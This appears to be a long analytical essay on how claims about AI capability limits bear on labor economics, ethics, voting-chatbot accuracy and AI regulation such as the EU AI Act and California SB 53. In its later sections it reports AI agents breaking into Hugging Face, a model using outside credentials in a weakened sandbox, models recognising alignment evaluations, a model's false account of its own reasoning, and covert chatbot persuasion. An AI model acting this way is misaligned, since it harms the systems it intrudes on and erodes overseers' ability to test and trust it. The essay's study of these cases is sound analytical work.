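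Even if AI caused the whole 5.3% decline, that figure would not be enough to work out how much of the work chatbots can do. About 5% of the work would disappear if chatbots could handle 30% of it and a sixth of call centres used them, or if they could handle only 5% of it and every call centre used them. In the first case, losses could grow far larger, while in the second the decline is nearly over. To tell which case holds, researchers would have to count the calls that still reach a person at call centres that have adopted chatbots.

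Layoff figures have a similar weakness. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of well over a million total layoffs a month. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. In a business survey by S&P Global, the share of companies reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. This comparison gives a company that lost ten people the same weight as one that lost ten thousand.

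The figures for output are the easiest to misread. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effects of the stock market boom are included. The second figure is close to Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it measures spending on AI, which would raise GDP for a while even if the models were useless. Furman calls the evidence for productivity gains "debatable and not large". As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise found no evidence of transformation in seven of the 12 economic indicators it follows.

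The aggregate data so far are compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with very capable models that firms have been slow to adopt. One call centre that ran well for a year without staff would be stronger evidence against a claimed limit than any of these statistics.

### How long a limit would have to last

Knowing about even a short-lived limit could benefit a firm. If a $100,000 system for catching a model's errors saves $20,000 a month, it pays for itself in five months. The firm needs to know only that the limit will probably last that long, not whether it is fundamental. It can measure the limit on its own tasks and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

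A worker choosing a career needs a limit to last much longer. A two-year course that costs $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and then raises pay by $12,000 a year, breaks even seven years after it starts. Few limits on particular models have lasted that long. Even the first ARC-AGI puzzles remained difficult for models for only about five years, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in eight months. A worker would do better to consider which parts of an occupation depend on a licence, physical presence or customers who want to deal with a person. These can change too, but usually more slowly than the models.

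Finance ministries need to look ahead a decade or more, because pensions and public debt depend on long-run growth. In an economy of $30 trillion, the difference between Acemoglu's 0.66% and the 4.3% that follows from a task share of 30% is worth about $1.1 trillion a year by the end of the decade. If the government collects 17% of that, its revenue differs by nearly $190 billion a year. A limit that held for only two or three years would hardly narrow this range. Even a proof that AI could never affect more than 19.9% of tasks would leave a range from 0.66% to 2.9% at Acemoglu's cost savings, depending on how many of those tasks firms find it profitable to automate.

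## What limits would and would not settle in ethics

Ethical arguments about AI often contain unstated assumptions about what the systems can do. People who debate whether software should be allowed to decide who receives a benefit usually assume that it can identify who qualifies. That assumption was wrong for MIDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. One of the claimants, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

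### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this case and argues that scholars, journalists and lawmakers too often assume that deployed AI works. We can weigh the benefits of a working product against harms such as a loss of privacy, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh, and deploying it is already wrong.

This also affects questions about fairness and explanation. MIDAS would not have been acceptable even if it had falsely accused every ethnic group at the same rate. A right to an explanation meant to help people improve their chances next time is worth little if the decisions do not reflect anything real.

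Raji and colleagues examined 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after deployment, and false claims about what a product can do. Impossible tasks are the clearest case in which a limit settles an ethical question. Software meant to detect criminality from a person's face cannot work, because a face does not contain that information. A better model would not help, so nobody needs to weigh the benefits.

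The argument is harder to apply to an LLM, which may answer one question well and the next one badly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces the four groups, notes that it is hard to design representative tests of general-purpose systems, and therefore hard to say definitely whether the systems work. Raji and colleagues also called the fear of AI too intelligent to control "extremely premature", and thought that worries about misuse of language models tended to ignore what the models could not do. After the proofs of 2026, assuming that a system does not work can be as badly wrong as assuming that it does, so one has to check for each use.

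### Reliance, consent and blame

Whether someone is justified in relying on a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm an error would do and how easily she could check. Suppose that 12% of answers about voting would cause a voter who relied on them to lose her vote, and that looking up the rule on an official website takes five minutes and always catches the mistake. Checking is worthwhile if she would give up more than about 42 minutes (5/0.12) to save her vote. At an error rate of 1%, it is worthwhile only if she would give up more than eight hours. Knowing a model's limits can therefore show whether trusting an answer was careless or reasonable.

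To give informed consent, a user needs a rough idea of how large the risk of error is and on which questions it is highest. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes provides neither, since it is true both of a system that is wrong once in ten thousand answers and of one that is wrong every third time. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Michigan, not Russell, chose MIDAS, so no warning to the state could have made him a willing participant.

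Blame depends on what each party knew or should have known. A developer can be at fault for not testing for a weakness before anyone has measured it, or for releasing the product without a repair or a warning afterwards. A user who ignores a clear warning is partly responsible if she had a practical way to act on it.

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a limit could at most excuse a company for its model's failure to answer every question correctly. It would not excuse the false answers the model gives, even if the company argued that LLMs inevitably hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, and the company chose to let it answer instead.

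### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six models on voting in ten American states (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). For each state, they asked 15 ordinary questions about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions that contained a false or disputed claim. They asked every question in English and in Spanish, with web search on.

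The models handled the leading questions well, and none endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. They did worse on ordinary questions. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% omitted something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. Of the Spanish answers, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

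GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The top two differ by only eight questions out of 150, and each question was asked once, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap between these two and the rest is too large to be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or disputes over their election rules, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country.

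Other tests gave very different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes Forum AI's study of four leading chatbots. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. PBS reported on an earlier test, in which experts at a Columbia University workshop rated the answers of five models from the time of GPT-4.

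| Test | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia workshop, early 2024 | Answers rated inaccurate | More than 50% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Answers with a verifiable factual error | 7% (Google), 8% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | The same | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June 2026 | Outdated or wrong answers | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

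The questions, models and definitions of an error all differ across the table, so it does not show that chatbots got better until early 2026 and then worse. Even the 0% needs careful interpretation, because Google replaced many of its written summaries with bare lists of links during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, with nine words of text, and could hardly have contained a factual error.

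States United also distinguishes an accurate answer from an adequate one. In the second round, ChatGPT left out candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers overall. But when asked where to vote, it mentioned the site 88% of the time. ChatGPT cannot know a user's address, and it handled that limit properly by sending people to a source that doesn't have it.

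Meta's objection to the Columbia test still matters. The company told CBS News that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its consumer product mostly directed people to official sources when given the same prompts. Anthropic's head of trust and safety acknowledged that language models sometimes hallucinate, and OpenAI promised to keep improving its approach.

Meta had a point, because voters use a model with its scaffold, and the limits of that combination can differ from those of the model alone. The same doubt applies to five of the six models tested in June 2026, which the researchers reached through a developer interface that may lack the public apps' safeguards. For the sixth, they used Meta's public chatbot, which had the lowest score, but they had to collect its answers by hand and warn against comparing them directly with the rest. A company that believes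 its product does better than the tested version is best placed to show it, by publishing the product's error rate.

### What a provider owes when it cannot predict the next error

Suppose that a million people ask a chatbot about voting, and that each answer independently has a 12% chance of misleading the user. The provider cannot identify in advance who will be misled, but it can predict that about 120,000 people will be, and it will almost certainly be right to within a thousand. Not knowing which answers will be wrong may excuse the provider for a particular mistake, but not for the decision to offer the service with that error rate, since it knew roughly how many people would be misled.

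Similarly, drug makers cannot tell which patient will have a rare side effect, yet we expect them to measure how often it occurs, warn people and keep monitoring the drug once it is on sale. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider owes voters a published error rate, a link to the official source, and a correction if it has misled them and can still reach them.

Errors are also more predictable than an average suggests. A provider that has seen the June results knows that its answers are more likely to be wrong in Spanish and that recently changed rules are a risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers. The provider can have the model answer cautiously in these cases, or only pass on the official page. Doing nothing about the gap between the languages would also raise a question of fairness that the overall average hides.

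It could also improve the sources. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that drew on nonpartisan data from the website Ballotpedia. In an experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas during the 2024 election, users rated the guide accurate and unbiased. These ratings are encouraging but do not establish that the guide was accurate, since people who consult a guide often cannot tell when it is wrong.

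A provider could answer that voters would also make mistakes without its chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Cornell professor David Rand gave an AI an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed his choices. Many voters in such elections would otherwise know almost nothing about the candidates, so an imperfect summary may be an improvement.

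This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it does not remove the duties. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 150 would get the rules wrong on their own and 120 would get them wrong with the chatbot. The chatbot helps on balance, but perhaps only 50 of the 120 would have been wrong anyway. In that case, it corrected 100 people and misled 70 who would otherwise have been right. Those 70 can reasonably complain if a link to the official site would have protected them with almost no burden on anyone else.

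### Advice that people can act on

People also ask chatbots for help when much more than a vote is at stake. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether models can advise people who have rights on paper that they cannot use. For instance, the right to leave an employer is of little use to a migrant worker whose visa depends on that employer. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that we should judge how well off people are by what they are actually able to do.

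The researchers wrote 400 messages based on conditions that United Nations agencies and Human Rights Watch have documented in more than 80 regions. The messages never state the constraint. In one, an Afghan girl mentions seeing Persian children at the metro and asks how to send money to her family in Kabul when "the mister" takes all of it. A careful reader would infer that someone is making her beg in Tehran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether she was in France, because of the metro. Gemini 3 Flash suggested negotiating with the man if it was safe, but negotiating could provoke violence. People from the relevant regions recognised the situation in 189 of the 200 messages they checked, so the clues are usually sufficient.

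A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5, with higher scores always better. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Understands the situation | Advice is feasible | Tone | Advice is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
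| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| Llama | 2.59 | 1.62 | 2.49 | 2.07 |

All 15 models scored lower on feasible advice than on understanding, by an average of 0.81 points, or 24%. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a constraint and then give advice that ignores it. The examples support this, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two scores have different marking rules, and a 4 for feasibility may be harder to earn than a 4 for understanding.

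Differences between models are more informative, because the same rules apply to all of them. The gap was 0.97 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is not a fixed property of language models. Safety improved much less. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best safety score, but it scored barely higher than Kimi K2.6, whose advice was far less feasible.

A further doubt concerns the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also one of the models tested. It did not rank itself first, but it could still favour answers that resemble its own or miss dangers it has no information about. It agreed closely with annotators from the regions on a sample of replies (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81), but the researchers had revised the marking rules until agreement was high, which may inflate that figure. A second judge, GPT-5.5, ranked the models it scored in the same order, and 90%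 of its scores were within one point of the first judge's, though one point is more than the average gap. Using 400 messages would cancel out most random disagreement but not a bias that both judges share.

A low safety score also does not by itself show that the model missed something it should have noticed. For these scores, the judge treated the full background as known, including dangers that nobody could have inferred from the message. That is a sensible way to measure harm, since bad advice can endanger someone even when the adviser could not have known better.

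A kind and confident reply from a model is poor evidence for users that the advice in it will work. When a woman in Bangladesh described her husband's abuse, six models referred her to the same legal aid organisation but gave six different phone numbers, none of which the organisation currently lists.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Better performance would ease every worry discussed so far, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some worries would remain however well computers performed. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do work that calls for respect, understanding and love between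 people, whether or not they can. He also objected to the suggestion that a computer could be a judge if we told it everything judges know.

Legitimacy is one such reason. If a model could predict every citizen's vote without error, cancelling the election and appointing the predicted winner would put the same person in office, but the citizens would not have chosen their government. By voting, citizens authorise a government as well as express their preferences, and a prediction cannot provide that authorisation, however accurate it is.

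Accountability is a less decisive reason to leave sentencing to judges. A judge has to answer for a sentence and can lose the post, while a model has nothing comparable to lose. But a court could make a named official responsible for every sentence that a model proposed. The argument therefore supports having a person who answers for the decision and can change it, but it does not show that this person must work out the sentence unaided.

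In close relationships, who does something can matter more than how well it is done. A daughter who learns that a chatbot wrote her father's letters to her may feel cheated even if the letters were better than he would have written. She wanted his attention, which the chatbot could not give on his behalf.

Some objections that seem to be about principle depend on what a system can do. We can test for this by imagining that the system performs perfectly and asking whether the objection remains. The objection that a judge must be able to show mercy loses much of its force if a model's sentencing is as sensitive to people's circumstances as that of the best judges. The objection that a defendant is owed the real reasons depends on whether a model can give them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers is a reason to worry about that now, but the problem may not be permanent.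 Weizenbaum also relied partly on a claim about ability. He believed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns because a computer does not grow up and live as people do. Evidence about what models understand is relevant to that belief, but not to his view that certain work belongs to people.

Even a sound reason for preferring a person to a model applies only when a suitable person is available. A frightened worker may do better to talk to a friend or a lawyer, but if she has neither, that is no reason for a model to withhold the correct phone number for her embassy.

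### Consciousness and moral status

How people should treat the models is also an ethical question. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the term "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for concluding that a model has no mind because it cannot do something like count the letters in a word. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and feelings. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we cannot recall what happened 742 days ago.

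Cappelen and Dever go much further and argue that ChatGPT really does understand questions and have beliefs, but one can accept their point about failures without accepting that. The point needs a qualification, since a failure can be evidence against a particular mental capacity. A system that lost track of every goal after one sentence would be a poor candidate for having plans. But consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, is not tied to any agreed task. Newborn babies can suffer, even though they would fail almost any test we give to language models.

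Success would not settle the matter either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It would pass any test of conversation, but few people would think it felt anything.

Many researchers therefore look at how a system is built. Millière and Buckner report that even philosophers who think a machine could be conscious broadly agree that LLMs lack features required by leading theories of consciousness. They cite David Chalmers and a team led by Patrick Butlin. The missing features include recurrent processing (feedback loops that maintain internal states) and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system.

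These limits come from a design that can change. Chalmers suggested that extended systems with senses, a body and a workspace could be built within a decade, and Butlin and colleagues saw no obvious technical barrier. A model that writes a chain of thought already uses its own output as input, and a scaffold can give several models a shared memory. Whether these arrangements count as the missing features depends on how one interprets the theories.

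Biological naturalists reject the whole approach because they think consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of a living body with a metabolism, so a silicon chip is unlikely to have it however the program is organised. They and their opponents could agree on every test score and every detail of the architecture and still disagree about whether the model is conscious. Asking the model would not help, because a system trained on human writing about feelings can produce such writing whether or not it has any. Fluency still seems to sway people. In a survey of American adults that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and heavier users tended to attribute more.

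Limits on ability matter more if moral status can also rest on having desires. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help to achieve a goal. He also argues that desires require more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning. Most LLM agents get their goals from their designers. Researchers could test whether a system forms and keeps goals of its own. If it kept failing, that would count against the idea that it has desires in this sense.

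### Which questions a limit would settle

No limit settles an ethical question without a moral premise, but sometimes the premise is one that hardly anyone would dispute.

| Question | What a known limit does | What else the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| May a company sell software that detects criminality from faces? | Settles it | Only that selling something that cannot work is wrong |
| May a provider promise that its voting answers are always right? | Settles it | Only that false promises are wrong |
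| Should a voter act on an answer without checking it? | Informs it | The stakes and the effort of checking |
| May a charity offer a chatbot to people who have no other adviser? | Informs it | How they would manage without it |
| May a court let a model decide sentences? | Settles it if the model does badly, but not if it does well | Legitimacy and accountability |
| May predicted votes replace an election? | Leaves it untouched | What gives a government its authority |
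| Can a model suffer? | Leaves it untouched if the limit is on performance, may inform it if the limit is on the design | Which theory of consciousness is true |

A sentencing decision must be both competent and legitimate, so evidence that a model is incompetent is enough to rule it out, but evidence that it is competent would leave the question of legitimacy open. How long a limit will last matters for some decisions and not others. A provider deciding what its chatbot should tell voters in October only needs to know how the chatbot performs in October. But someone who wants to bar models from sentencing permanently cannot rely on error rates alone, because that argument will fail as soon as a model makes fewer errors than judges do.

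## How law and policy use claims about limits

Regulators risk acting too late if they wait for experts to agree about what a model can do, and risk restricting something harmless if they act on a guess. Lawmakers in Europe and California have dealt with this by basing duties on the amount of computation used in training, which companies can calculate. They mostly leave companies to investigate what their models can and can't do.

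### The European threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to establish directly, so the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has them. The threshold was unchanged in the 27 July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51*.

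Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

nearly four times the threshold. A company can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) tell providers to do so, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the line.

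Training computation is an imperfect measure of ability. GPT-5 multiplied far better when it reasoned for longer, with no change in its training computation. Better methods also let developers get more ability from the same computation. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's testing rules assumed that the rules would apply to 5–15 companies. In a 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks.

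A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply the evidence. That evidence can include benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those results based on scaling trends. Such forecasts are much less reliable for particular tasks than for a model's average loss. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

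The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. This fits Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, on which a model may be able to do something it refuses to do.

The legal test, though, is about a model's rank rather than any particular danger. The Commission says that "high-impact" has no fixed level and will change as models improve. To rebut the presumption, a provider would therefore have to show that its model trails the leaders, which is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If the best models of 2026 have a dangerous ability, a model released in 2029 with the same ability might no longer count as one of the most advanced. The Commission could still designate it on other grounds, such as its impact. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law instead of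 resolving it.

### What European providers have to test

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which providers can sign as one way to comply with the Act. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

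The code requires testers to work at least as hard at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it would have in normal use. It suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. This partly answers the question of how much elicitation is enough, which Shah and colleagues left open, though a determined attacker could spend far longer. Companies then have to add a safety margin in case the testers missed something or the model improves later.

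They must normally also bring in independent evaluators. One exception is a model that scores no higher than an already assessed model on a set of quick benchmarks, provided there is no other reason to think it more dangerous. This avoids repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but it relies on the quick benchmarks to detect any new ability that matters.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that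 new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### California's rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is ten times the European figure, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

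These large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. But each company decides what level of capability would create such a risk and how to test for it. The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so whether a risk counts depends on how much the model adds.

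The law requires companies to disclose their claims about limits but sets no standard for those claims. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to produce evidence for later rules, since the companies have most of the expertise and the state can check what they say. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start while the technology changes so quickly. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

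In the summer of 2026, during SB 53's first year, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some other harms and some kinds of deception by a model also count. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported, even though the law was meant to collect this kind of evidence about models' abilities.

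California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Congress could override parts of the law first. A bipartisan discussion draft would block state rules on model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

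### Thresholds the companies set themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any law required them. The table lists the main thresholds in the 2025 versions.

| Company | Threshold | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 | Significantly helping someone with a basic technical education to make a biological or similar weapon | Stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model |
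| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" | High: meaningfully helping a novice to create a known biological threat | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Giving substantial help to people planning a mass-casualty attack | A response plan once tests show that the model is getting close |

All three describe capabilities in terms of what a person could do with the model's help, which no benchmark measures directly. To place its model below a threshold, a company has to argue that the model cannot give such help.

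### How to argue that a model is unable

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. It has five steps.

1. **Choose a threat.** For example, someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience uses the model to produce a dangerous virus.
2. **Find an easier proxy task.** Nobody can ethically run the real thing, so the testers use something that any model able to guide this person should also be able to do, such as answering written questions about why laboratory procedures fail.
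3. **Elicit fully.** They give the model good prompts, tools and plenty of computation, switch off its refusals and fine-tune it.
4. **Show failure.** The model still does badly.
5. **Add a margin.** The result has to leave room for better elicitation after release.

Suppose experts judge that a model scoring below 60% on the written questions could not guide the novice, and that better scaffolds have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points within a year. The argument holds for a model that scores 35%, since a similar gain would bring it to 50%. If a model already scores 50%, the argument fails even though that score is below 60%, because better scaffolds might raise it to 65%.

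The argument depends most on the second step. If a model could help the novice in some way that the questions don't cover, for instance by watching a video of the experiment and pointing out a mistake, failing the questions would not rule out the threat. The fourth step assumes that the model answers as well as it can. This has become harder to check, because models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model held anything back.

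Inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous task, also stop working as models improve. Once a model passes an easier test used as a proxy for that task, testers need a harder one, but passing the proxy does not show that the model can do the real task. For a time, the company can neither establish the danger nor rule it out.

Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed its threshold, but said it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with the Level 3 protections. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology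 without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Companies now rely less on arguing that their models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and put more emphasis on regular reports about the overall risk from its models. In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security. One piece of evidence came from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed testing environment), where the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios. This shows what the model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. An argument based on such evidence can still hold as models become more capable, but it depends much more on the model behaving the same way in tests as it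 would elsewhere.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to Opus 4 can be reasonable even if the model never had the dangerous capability. Suppose that, if the model has the capability, a safeguard would prevent a harm 100 times as large as the burden of adopting it. The safeguard is worth having once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1%, because the expected harm prevented is then larger than the burden. If the safeguard would prevent only half of the harm, the probability has to exceed 2%.

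*q*, which measures how uncertain we are about the model, is easily confused with the model's success rate per attempt. Testers might be certain that a model can find a working attack once in 200 tries. Then *q* is 100% even though the success rate is only 0.5%, and an attacker who can recognise a working attack would have a 99% chance of getting one within 1,000 tries.

A run of failures that puts the success rate below 1% does not bring *q* below 1% either, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or tools. In the earlier example of a failed search, the tests would find the capability 90% of the time if it existed, so their failure lowered its probability from 50% to 9%. The safeguard would still be worthwhile at that probability. The tests would have to find an existing capability 99% of the time to bring *q* just below 1%.

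The same arithmetic can justify excessive safeguards. If the harm is a million units, the safeguard is worthwhile at a probability of one in a million, and no test could bring *q* that low. Anyone could then justify a safeguard by imagining a worse disaster. If the harm is really 5 units and not 100, the safeguard is worthwhile only above 20%. Costs also add up. A company that guards against 50 separate threats, each with a *q* of 0.5%, spends 50 units to prevent an expected loss of 25.

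Some of these burdens fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters of the kind it later used for Opus 4, which refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and made the model about 24% more expensive to run. A biologist whose legitimate question is refused gets nothing in return. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and makes society more fragile if a safeguard fails.

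Precautions based on weak evidence have also looked excessive in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, such as automated fake news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably did little harm, but a permanent ban based on the same fears would have been a serious mistake.

The California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which warns that acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or useless, while waiting may leave no time to act if capabilities jump. One reason to act early is that a company can switch off a filter in a day but can't recall a model once it has published the parameters. Models have often passed limits that experts predicted, so it makes sense to prefer precautions that are easy to undo and to set a date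 for reviewing them.

### The case of political persuasion

Research on political persuasion shows how quickly the evidence for a rule can change. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of different sizes write 720 messages about ten American political issues, then tested the messages on about 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank rapidly, and the best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

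A lawmaker could reasonably have concluded that larger models needed no special rules on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would handle it through its usage policies, which forbid political campaigning. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September.

But the study varied only the size of the model, and each person read a single message. In a second study that year, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 models about 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it as much as 27% more persuasive. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate. With persuasion training, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could match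 GPT-4o. By the rule of thumb above, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, a fourteenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would not cover it.

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

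| Finding | Rule it would have supported |
|---|---|
| Larger models write only slightly more persuasive messages (2025) | No extra duties on persuasion for larger models |
| Persuasion training matters more than size (2025) | Tests of models after such training, whatever their size |
| AI beats expert persuaders (June 2026) | Rules for AI campaigners and fundraisers at least as strict as those for people |
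| Covert persuasion has little effect over eight weeks (November 2026) | Priority for open persuasion over hidden slant |

The four findings are compatible because each is about a different way of using a model, and a rule based on any one would have been wrong for some of the others. The European code's description of harmful manipulation mentions both long conversations and influence that people can't detect. The November study suggests that undetectable influence matters less than feared, at least for one policy and a chatbot that waited for the subject to come up.

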